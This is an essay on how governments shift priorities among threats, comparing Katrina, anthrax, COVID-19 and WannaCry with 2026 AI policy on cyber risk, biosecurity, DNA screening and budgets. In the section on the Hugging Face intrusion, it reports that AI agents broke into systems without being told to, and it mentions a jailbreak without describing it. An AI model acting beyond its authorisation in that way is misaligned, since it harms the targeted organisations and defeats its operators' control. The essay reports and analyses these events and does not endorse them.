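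The clearest example of one threat crowding out preparation for others is a small one from New Orleans. Before Hurricane Katrina, the city asked to use federal grant money for some inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that its police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Officials refused because the rules tied most spending to weapons of mass destruction.

The same inquiries also contain evidence to the contrary. The grants could be spent on equipment that served both purposes, and in 2004 they paid for more than $1 billion of it, including $925 million for communications. Some of this equipment probably helped in other disasters, but it may have helped less in Katrina. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, told the House inquiry that the storm had knocked out many of the communications systems. The inquiry also found that FEMA's response was in some respects greater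 than ever before.

FEMA had also failed badly before terrorism dominated its work. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, outside reviewers compared the agency to "a patient in triage" and criticised its leadership and irregular funding. It improved in the 1990s under an experienced director. But when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the director, Michael Brown, and most of his closest staff had come to the agency with little or no experience of emergency management. Poor leadership can therefore explain part of the failure, whether or not terrorism took attention away from natural disasters. The Senate committee found no evidence that putting FEMA in a security department was a problem, but it called separating preparedness from response a mistake.

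The evidence for crowding out is fairly strong for FEMA's training and its role in preparedness, and weaker for total spending on natural hazards. Grants in both categories grew between 2001 and 2005, so looking at grants alone would miss the decline of the teams that had to manage a disaster.

Katrina did little to reverse the balance. The 2006 grant rules let states prepare for other catastrophes only through activities that also built capabilities against terrorism. In 2019 about 75% of FEMA's preparedness grants still went to programmes linked to counterterrorism, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *FEMA spending priorities not on natural disasters*, which cites GAO. A spokeswoman for Florida's emergency managers told the newspaper that the state used its grant to prepare for hurricanes, floods and cyberattacks as well as terrorism, but Florida's requests for that year included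 SWAT training and bomb detection.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The letters arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the spending that followed. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents. This mainly expanded preparedness, since few buyers other than governments would want such products.

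Kinds of biodefence differ in how much they can help in other emergencies. GAO considered it useful in many emergencies to be able to distribute medicine to large numbers of people, isolate infectious patients and cope with a surge in hospital admissions. An anthrax vaccine, by contrast, does not protect anyone from influenza or a coronavirus. A country could therefore spend billions on biodefence and still be poorly prepared for a natural pandemic. It is hard to judge how much the spending after 2001 helped during COVID-19, because a country that coped badly might have coped worse without it.

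Congress also noticed a natural biological threat during the alarm about terrorism. In the mid-2000s, fear of avian influenza led policymakers to reconsider how the government handles public health emergencies and who is legally liable for vaccines, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The virus never caused a pandemic. The case shows that a government can prepare for more than one kind of threat at a time, and can do so before a disaster happens.

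### COVID-19 and the attention of Congress

DeLeo and colleagues also measured attention to disease outbreaks by counting references to COVID-19, Ebola, SARS and two kinds of influenza in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They then compared the counts with the number of cases. They report that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, went with almost 70% more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300% more articles in the *Times*. For SARS, the equivalent figures were 16% and 32%.

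These percentages may be too low. DeLeo and colleagues seem to read their model's coefficients directly as percentages, but coefficients in this kind of model normally describe changes in the logarithm of a count. If these do too, entries in the *Congressional Record* would have roughly doubled. The study also covers less than a year of the pandemic. Its finding that COVID-19 drew exceptional attention is therefore more reliable than any of the exact figures.

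COVID-19 did not fit the strict definition of a focusing event. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, it affected the whole world rather than one place, and officials knew about it before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that a threat can also take over the agenda when cases accumulate quickly and the crisis continues for months.

A crisis can evidently use up legislators' time long before it uses up a rich country's money. Between March and June 2020 the House held three series of votes, all on COVID-19, and Congress delayed other legislation until later in the year. Spending still grew enormously. By the third quarter of 2020 Congress had passed 11 laws related to the pandemic, including one that provided $8.3 billion for the immediate response and another that authorised $2 trillion, mostly to limit the economic damage.

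Very little of this money was for the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues found that none of the 11 laws tried to change policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis. They expected reforms to follow once the pandemic receded, and compared these with the changes after September 2001. Internationally, at least, the urgency faded before reforms were agreed. Countries took more than three years to negotiate the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025, according to The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and geopolitics. The agreement is legally binding, but the organisation can't directly enforce it and the United States is not taking part. Chatham House, a London think tank that has compared past crises to draw lessons for AI, says provisions on long-term funding for preparedness are missing or non-binding. Spending during a pandemic is therefore a poor guide to how well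 prepared a country will be for the next one.

### WannaCry

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. More than a third of the trusts that run English hospitals found their files encrypted. Others shut down their systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. The attack cost the National Health Service £92 million. WannaCry exploited a known software flaw. An independent researcher stopped its spread on the evening of the attack by buying a web domain.

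The main changes were national. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises and made its central emergency unit consider cyber risks. The National Cyber Security Centre, then still new, gained authority because it had the expertise to coordinate the response. Chatham House found almost no new governance at the international level, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready, but it says the attack helped states clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure should be off limits.

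These changes are evidence that Britain gave cyber more priority, but they don't show where the staff came from or what else those people might have done. Without figures for other threats, WannaCry can't be counted as a case of either crowding out or expansion. Possible spillover is easier to identify, because a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better prepared for a power cut as well as a cyberattack.

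### Why some crises leave institutions behind

Chatham House identifies four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting governance. First, people have to see the event as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure. Second, someone needs authority that others accept as legitimate, so that decisions don't stall. Third, existing channels, such as laws, agencies or international forums, let officials carry out decisions. Fourth, enough of the important governments and companies must have an incentive to maintain the reforms after the emergency.

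| Crisis | What helped | What was missing | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | Well-understood causes, central banks with emergency powers, and harm to all major economies at once | A strong voice for poorer countries | The Financial Stability Board, stricter capital rules for banks, and the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States |
| WannaCry | A national agency with technical credibility, and informal contacts between companies and officials | An international body with jurisdiction | A more centralised British response to cyber crises |
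| COVID-19 | Urgency and global reach | Agreement about the virus's origin, trust in experts, and a World Health Organization with powers of enforcement | Little that could manage another global threat, in Chatham House's view |

The financial crisis comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It mostly gave more power to existing institutions, including central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies. COVID-19 killed far more people, with excess deaths estimated at 19 million to 36 million, but governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another. The scale of a disaster evidently does not determine how much governments reform afterwards.

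Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Option Space argues that this would have been much harder without the agency, because the Soviet Union was already a member and both sides in the Cold War trusted its experts. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same official severity rating and the same agency was available, but it led only to a non-binding plan. An existing agency is therefore not enough to secure a binding agreement. There may also have been less left to do in 2011, because the Chernobyl conventions were already in force.

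Lasting institutions can also come from smaller events. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. After Chernobyl, that body became the model for an international association of nuclear operators.

A lasting institution does not necessarily lead to balanced preparedness. The American terrorism grants lasted so well that they still accounted for most of the money in 2019. Chatham House's four factors help explain how a response survives, but they can also keep money and staff on one threat after another has become more dangerous.

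### How much these cases can prove

Famous crises are a biased sample. Katrina prompted several inquiries because so much went wrong, whereas a government that neglects a threat and is lucky may never face an inquiry. Investigators are also unlikely to be interested in cases where other programmes continued normally. Chatham House chose its three crises for their differences in impact and response, not at random. The Option Space chose well-documented cases that people often mention in debates about AI, and describes its conclusions as a rough map, not a predictive model.

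The witnesses also had interests to protect. Brown could defend his record by blaming the department for taking his money and staff, and the department's officials had reason to deny it. Warnings from before the storm are better evidence, because nobody could have shaped them to fit the outcome. In April 2005, four months before Katrina, Dave Liebersbach, president of the association of state emergency managers, told a House subcommittee that FEMA had coped with the hurricanes of 2004 thanks to older programmes. He predicted that the country would fail in a similar season five years later if it kept neglecting those programmes. His members had an interest in the grants, but his explanation fits a gradual loss of capacity better than a sudden one.

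If that explanation is right, crowding out may go unnoticed for years after attention moves to another threat. Experienced people stay for a while and old plans still work, so the first emergencies go well. Vacancies, cancelled training and refused requests would probably show the damage earlier than budget totals or the outcome of the next emergency.

Work on one AI threat is also more likely to help with others when it goes into response rather than prevention. Specialists who can isolate a compromised network would be useful against both a criminal and an escaped AI agent, but a team that tests whether a model can hack a bank learns very little about whether the model could help someone grow a virus.

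## The turn to cyber risk in 2026

From April to August 2026, nearly everything the American government did about dangerous AI models concerned hacking. Biological weapons had been at least as prominent in its plans a year earlier, and they became prominent again in autumn 2026. The orders and announcements of 2026 are good evidence of what officials paid attention to, but weaker evidence of whether work on other threats lost money or staff.

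### Priorities before April

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. In it, he told officials to replace a 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and so might someone who wanted to assemble a dangerous virus. To screen an order, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the sequence is linked to a known pathogen or toxin. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance.

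The administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It said that institutions with federal research funding should have to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, and that the government should enforce this instead of relying on assurances. It also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The plan's cyber security measures included a new centre for sharing information about AI-related threats.

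DNA screening had unusually broad support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum to security concerns shared by both parties, an industry that wanted binding rules, and several biosecurity incidents. Even so, the new screening policy missed its August 2025 deadline and was about eight months overdue when Anthropic announced Mythos. It eventually appeared 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Biological risk ranked high in American strategy, but the government acted on it with little urgency even before alarm about hacking began to compete for its attention.

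### Mythos and the first reactions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that major companies with early access then warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Some officials reacted strongly, including Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, who called for developers to have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug makers do with new drugs.

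In London, Liz Kendall published her open letter on 15 April to businesses that attackers might target, while officials in Washington were discussing whether to control the models. The two approaches probably differed more because of jurisdiction than because of any disagreement about the threat, since Britain had little power over what an American company released.

Trump withdrew a draft executive order on AI oversight on 21 May. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written with Nguyen, that the draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, which raised fears that American companies would fall behind China. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days and kept most of the rest. The dispute was about how long a review should last, and seems not to have covered whether the government should review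 models for anything besides hacking.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

In the opening section of the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump promised to confront "any and all threats to our country", but the measures that follow all concern computers. Besides the clearinghouse for software flaws and the directives on civilian networks, he told officials to prioritize defending national security systems and military networks, and to hire more cyber specialists. In section 4, he told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

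Only section 3 covers the release of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA set the threshold on the classified cyber benchmark, in consultation with NIST and others. The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this lets one official both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

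The order gives no role to the health or energy departments. It mentions health care only by listing rural hospitals among organisations that might need cyber security tools. It does not name CAISI.

The cyber-only threshold will often cover general-purpose models that can help a biologist, because the strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at many things. Once the government has early access to a model, the order does not stop officials from testing its biological skills. The threshold leaves a larger gap for specialised biological design tools, which may be dangerous without being able to hack anything.

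Vinh Nguyen, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, would widen the category to include the most advanced systems for autonomous operations and scientific reasoning, but he warns that too wide a definition would overwhelm the few people able to do the testing. Ferren thinks a lack of people already explains the Treasury's unusually large role in the order, since it may be one of the few departments with capacity left after more than a year of cuts to the federal cyber workforce.

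A directive to federal agencies followed on 10 June. Two days later the government did something that the order had not mentioned.

### The June restrictions

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Published accounts of the restriction differ.

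The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked public access to Fable, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a ban on worldwide access to Mythos. These accounts may be compatible. Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. If Commerce relied on this rule, it may have banned only foreign users, and Anthropic may have withdrawn the models from everyone because it could not check each user's nationality.

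It is doubtful that the law allowed this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a "strained fit". It argues, among other things, that a user has only potential access to answers the model has not yet produced, and that the Commerce Department's own export office has said potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. But in May 2025 Trump's officials had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the category covering them.

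The reason for the restriction is also uncertain. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the restriction apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic claimed that many openly available models had the same weakness. Transformer complained that the government had made its decision without a formal test or agreed threshold, and the benchmark Trump had ordered ten days earlier was not due until August.

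Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) calls the request pressure, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the government barred a public release. The restrictions on Anthropic ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say officials lifted those on OpenAI at about the same time, but the Center for American Progress cites a report that OpenAI did not get approval for a broad launch until 8 July.

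Trump stated in the June order that it created no licensing requirement. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning one, both concluded that the government was now licensing frontier models in practice. Whether or not this was licensing, officials used their strongest power over AI that summer out of concern about hacking.

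### The secret framework

The order also required a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that White House officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when they went to a briefing a few days later. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials were still keeping the framework confidential in September, and neither they nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review.

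Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have widened it beyond cyber. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. CAISI's evaluations include biological and chemical ones, so reviewers may be testing models for more than the order requires. But officials have published nothing that changes the order's definition, and a company whose model is dangerous only in biology still has no formal reason to submit it.

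Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that companies may also have a reason to keep quiet about risks. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer that found dangerous biological skills in its next model might hesitate to tell the government, and officials would then lose time they needed to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call this "governance by streetlight", because threats get attention only if officials happen to see them.

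### After the Hugging Face intrusion

In spring the debate had mostly been about people using AI to attack computers. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and officials had to consider AI agents themselves as attackers. By the end of the summer several companies had disclosed similar incidents, and members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress, which had mainly criticised the government for doing too much in secret, cited these incidents as a reason for Congress to regulate.

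Warnings from people at AI companies also drew attention to loss of control. CBS News reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It is hard to say how much of the later policy was a response to the intrusion and how much to these warnings.

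Officials' measures against loss of control looked much like cyber policy. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, a one-page document in which the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the controls are meant, among other things, to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. In Britain, the AI minister chose a cyber security bill for his proposals on loss of control.

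The September accord widened the administration's public list of concerns by adding biosecurity and chemical threats, which the June order did not name. Its commitments were weaker, because the accord depends on companies keeping their word, whereas the June order set deadlines for government departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early October that responsibility lay with "the people at the labs", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He also called their warnings about existential risk alarmist.

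### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force's charter requires members to review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting "hacks, breaches, and other incidents". They must also recommend how the federal government could respond better under the powers it already has. Industry is to remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. The Force's report is due in February 2027.

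The Force met for the first time in mid-October and set up committees on reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. All three committees would be suited to handling a cyberattack. A separate study of risks, which the President's council of science advisers is leading with help from outside experts, covers biology. Clayton told CNBC that AI "amplifies" existing threats to digital infrastructure, including the systems that control water and electricity. The Force also told AI companies to report incidents and, according to Stan, warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

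The focus on cyber risk continued in November. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate the investigation and prosecution of crimes involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. By 23 November, a White House AI task force had produced recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to a summary by Newsroom America. The Senate Commerce Committee also sent its letter on cyber threats that month. On 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest simulation, which gave officials another reason to concentrate on hacking.

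### Biology returns

On the day of the Justice Department's announcement, the White House issued the overdue policy on synthetic DNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up a sequence. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

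This policy is much stronger than the 2024 framework. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. But Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them together. The policy also leaves out existing benchtop machines and anyone who does not take federal research money. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislators to merge them in 2027.

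The policy's legal basis is the biological research order of May 2025, and it does not extend the June order. Officials had been due to write it long before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. It therefore shows that work on biological risks continued during the alarm over cyber risks, but not that the alarm led officials to prepare for other AI threats.

Some biosecurity proposals focused on cyber risk. In September, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology announced two bills that would require CISA and its parent department to protect biotechnology firms and genetic data, as National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* reports. The bills address attacks on computers and would do little to stop someone from making a pathogen. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel outside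 government, addressed biological weapons more directly. Its *Seeking the Source*, which Homeland Security News Wire lists among recent work on biological threats, warns that AI could design biological agents that existing methods can't trace to an attacker.

Britain did more, announcing an AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October as part of a package that gave slightly more new money to biological defence than to cyber defence, according to figures in Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the official text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Most of this would also be useful in a natural epidemic. It will do less to stop a model from helping an attacker, which remains part of AISI's work.

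British ministers announced a large biological programme two days after governments and companies had rushed to fix two critical software flaws that AI had helped to find (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The cyber emergency evidently did not stop them from announcing it.

### Was it right to put cyber first?

There is a good case that it was. Mythos could already find serious flaws in software, so the danger was not just a forecast. Defenders such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks also used a private version to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that a few weeks' head start may have been all such companies needed. An emergency order can provide that head start, but it can't produce the vaccine that a biological threat might require.

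Britain's cyber security chief thought the models were exposing weaknesses rather than finding new kinds of attack. If so, governments already knew they needed to get organisations to install fixes and replace old systems. Spending on known remedies for a present danger is usually a sensible first step.

If the weaknesses are old, many organisations were vulnerable before Mythos and will remain so whatever the government does about new models. Ferren argues that many schools and water companies are more exposed through basic lapses than through any flaw that only AI could find. He adds that criminals may still find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords than to develop attacks with AI. Researchers have also reproduced some of Mythos's methods with models that anyone can download, so the head start may be short.

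The stronger objection is that the closest threat is not always the most urgent, because some threats take longer to prepare for. Suppose that a dangerous cyber model already exists and defenders need two months to prepare for it. Suppose also that an equally dangerous biological model will arrive in 18 months, but preparing for it takes 29 months, roughly the time from the May 2025 order to October 2027, when the new DNA screening policy comes fully into force. Officials who started on biology immediately would still be ready 11 months too late. If they dealt with cyber first, they would be 13 months late.

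Leicht and Phillips-Robins make this argument without the numbers. They want the government to start on DNA screening, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment before a biological equivalent of Mythos appears. SecureBio's warning about a "Bio Mythos" moment has the same purpose. Neither argument requires taking people away from software defence. Most people who fix software would be of little use in a vaccine programme, so a government can usually do both. Putting cyber first in June was reasonable, but it did not justify leaving biology out of the order, since adding a clause telling the health department to prepare would have taken very little effort.

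### Did attention concentrate, and did other threats lose?

The table shows the main actions of the year and the threats that each one addressed.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Threats addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | British open letter | Cyber |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Cyber |
| 12 June | American export controls on Mythos and Fable | Cyber |
| 29 September | White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical, AI systems gaining unintended access |
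| Mid-October | Super Intelligence Force's committees and risk study | Mainly cyber; the study also covers biosecurity and control of AI |
| 24 October | British funding package | Biological, cyber, testing of AI models |
| 5 November | American policy on synthetic DNA | Biological |

Governments focused on cyber risk from April to August, especially the American government. Their attention widened from late September, although most of the American government's practical work was still on hacking. These seven actions are a selection. A longer list would include routine, little-reported work on other threats and make the focus on cyber look weaker, but the three actions with the most force before the autumn were all about cyber.

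Political manipulation does not appear in the table, although the United States held congressional elections in November. The Center for American Progress raised a related worry, that a secret framework might let the administration give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the Democrats. Britain added interference in democracy to its risk register in July, but the threat played little part in the year's main decisions about AI models.

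It is harder to establish that cyber work crowded out work on biological threats. The best candidate is the DNA policy, which was already eight months late when Mythos appeared and took another seven months to arrive. Mythos can't have caused the first eight months of delay, but it might have caused some of the next seven if the officials writing the policy had to work on cyber instead. There is no public evidence that they did. British work on biological threats seems to have expanded, since the October package added money for both threats.

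The alarm about cyber risk may even have helped with loss of control, because officials who had spent the spring thinking about AI and hacking could readily make sense of what OpenAI's agents did in July. But they understood it mainly as a security failure, so the response included new demands to report incidents, with much less on how to stop a system that its operators can no longer control.

NIST is where cyber work is most likely to crowd out work on biology. Under the June order, its director must be consulted on the cyber benchmark, and CAISI is part of NIST. The DNA policy now also requires NIST to write screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers' systems. These duties are subject to available funding, and Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time. If cyber is drawing capacity away from biology, the first signs would probably be late screening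 standards and unfilled posts at NIST.

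## How departments, budgets and lobbying fix priorities

A government's priorities tend to last longer than the concern that led to them. If ministers stopped worrying about AI-assisted hacking, the people they had hired to deal with it would still have jobs, a budget and good arguments for keeping both. Likewise, a threat that worried nobody when the government allocated funding can receive very little for years.

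### How a priority becomes permanent

Priorities start to become fixed when a president or minister names an agency to lead. The agency hires specialists in the threat, who then write the next options paper, which sets out what ministers could do. They propose work they know how to do. Once the government funds this work, its cost enters the baseline, the level of spending officials assume will continue. The work then carries on without a new decision unless someone proposes a cut and defends it.

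The Trump administration's 2027 budget request for CAISI follows this pattern. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the $27 million request combined an $11 million base with a $16 million expansion, and only the expansion needed a new argument. British departments account for money in a similar way. In a spending memorandum on the UK Parliament website, officials explain an extra £40.5 million for the AI Exemplars programme because it is a change since the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years.

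Using the previous year's budget as a baseline can also keep funding low. CAISI received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, FedScoop reports, although the models it tests had improved greatly. The White House science office would get just under $8 million in 2027, also unchanged for two years, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

Budgets also respond slowly to events. The administration prepared its 2027 request before Mythos came out. In late September 2026, Congress had still not agreed on 2027 spending, and agencies were already drafting their 2028 requests, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). The first presidential request to reflect Mythos fully will therefore probably be the one for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, 18 months after the alarm over Mythos. In the meantime, Congress can give agencies instructions without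 increasing their budgets. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that senators proposed in November to keep the Treasury's cybersecurity account at $59 million. They also told the department to brief them on AI models that exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

Governments can move away from the previous year's budget by making departments justify all their spending from zero. Britain did this in its 2025 Spending Review, but the government described it as the first such review in nearly 18 years. Stable funding also has advantages, since a department that dismissed its virologists whenever attention shifted to another threat would lack them when it needed them.

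### Who owns each threat

The agencies responsible for cyber risks are stronger than those responsible for other AI risks. CISA, the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have operational duties as well as advisory ones, and a large private industry does similar work.

Intelligence agencies may also be gaining control of policy on frontier models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department was fighting them for that control, according to thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. By August, Leicht saw power moving from technology entrepreneurs to the agencies. He noted in *Locked Down* that the government often partly reverses such moves, but that "something usually sticks". If he is right, cyber risks will probably gain priority, because these agencies know far more about hacking than about virology.

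Many agencies share responsibility for biological risk. In the United States, the health and agriculture departments jointly keep the main list of controlled pathogens and toxins. NIST and CAISI work on standards and tests, though CAISI would probably need help from the energy or homeland security departments to build biological tests. CSIS, a think tank, wants the White House science office to help plan the next generation of DNA screening. *Deterrence by Resilience*, by a Harvard team (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), recommends a dedicated biosecurity team in the health department to coordinate the rest of government.

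Britain divides responsibility among the health security agency, the defence laboratory, AISI and now the AI Biosecurity Lab. Each may expect another to pay for work that is not clearly its own. The division also offers some protection, because cutting one body's budget cannot remove all the expertise.

Loss of control has mainly been the responsibility of AISI and CAISI, which are small and have no power to make a company shut down an AI agent. AISI studies whether models behave as intended and whether people can oversee models that don't. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, which gives AISI access to the centre of government.

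Britain's October Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A government body with operational duties would then be responsible for loss of control, as is already the case for cyber. But if the unit hires mostly cyber specialists, the policy options it proposes will probably focus on network security.

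### Budgets and staff

British ministers announced most of the new AI money in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). American cyber spending is harder to determine, partly because the government publishes a total for its National Intelligence Program but not the NSA's share. That total appears in ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. For American spending, the table uses financial years, which start the previous October.

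| Body or programme | Money and staff | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year; £120 million more announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | AI-specific | AI Security Institute; HM Treasury |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million appropriated for 2026, about $15 million including a loan; $27 million requested for 2027 | AI-specific | Institute for Progress |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | AI-specific | Professional Security |
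| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million, including £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab | AI-specific | HM Treasury |
| UK cyber defences, new money in the 2026 Budget | £154 million | Partly AI-specific | Professional Security |
| UK intelligence agencies, including the cyber centre's parent, GCHQ | A real-terms rise of £600 million over the Spending Review period | General | UK government |
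| UK National Biosecurity Centres | £1.83 billion | General | Defence Online |
| UK pandemic preparedness | About £1 billion | General | Defence Online |
| CISA | Lost about a third of its staff in a year | General | Horizon |
| US Treasury cybersecurity account | $59 million for 2026 | General | MeriTalk |
| US National Intelligence Program | $78.1 billion for 2026 | General | ExecutiveGov |

These sums should not be added together, because some are annual, others cover several years, and some overlap. The government did not say over what period AISI would receive its extra £120 million. The money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or about 45% if spread over four. Pinsent Masons reports that ministers pledged £240 million for AISI in the 2025 Spending Review, which probably includes much of the £66 million a year.

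Counting general spending causes a larger error, because it makes Britain appear to give biological threats almost 20 times the priority of cyber threats. The British biological programmes total about £3 billion, against £154 million for cyber. But most of that £3 billion is for laboratories and health protection that the country would need without AI, and the cyber figure leaves out what the intelligence agencies already spend. The AI-specific sums of £165 million for biology and £154 million for cyber are closer to a fair comparison, although some of the cyber money may have little to do with AI.

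Total American spending on biodefence is harder to calculate because the money comes from several departments. Project BioShield's original funding of $5.6 billion is too old a figure to show what the programme can spend now.

The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if it spent nothing on computing or management. The institute estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the work the AI Action Plan gives it, and $84 million to do all of it.

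In June 2026 a House committee unanimously backed a bill to authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The annual sum was less than the administration had requested for 2027. The bill would make it harder to abolish CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

### What Washington has lost

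CISA had too few staff and too little access to new models. The Institute for Progress says the agency still could not use Mythos weeks after the model's release.

CAISI has lost leaders and independence. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the administration had hired and fired one director within days in April (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, La Nación). The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI has also lost other staff and stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear the White House will soften findings on cyber or biological risks to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could give CAISI more influence, and perhaps more money.

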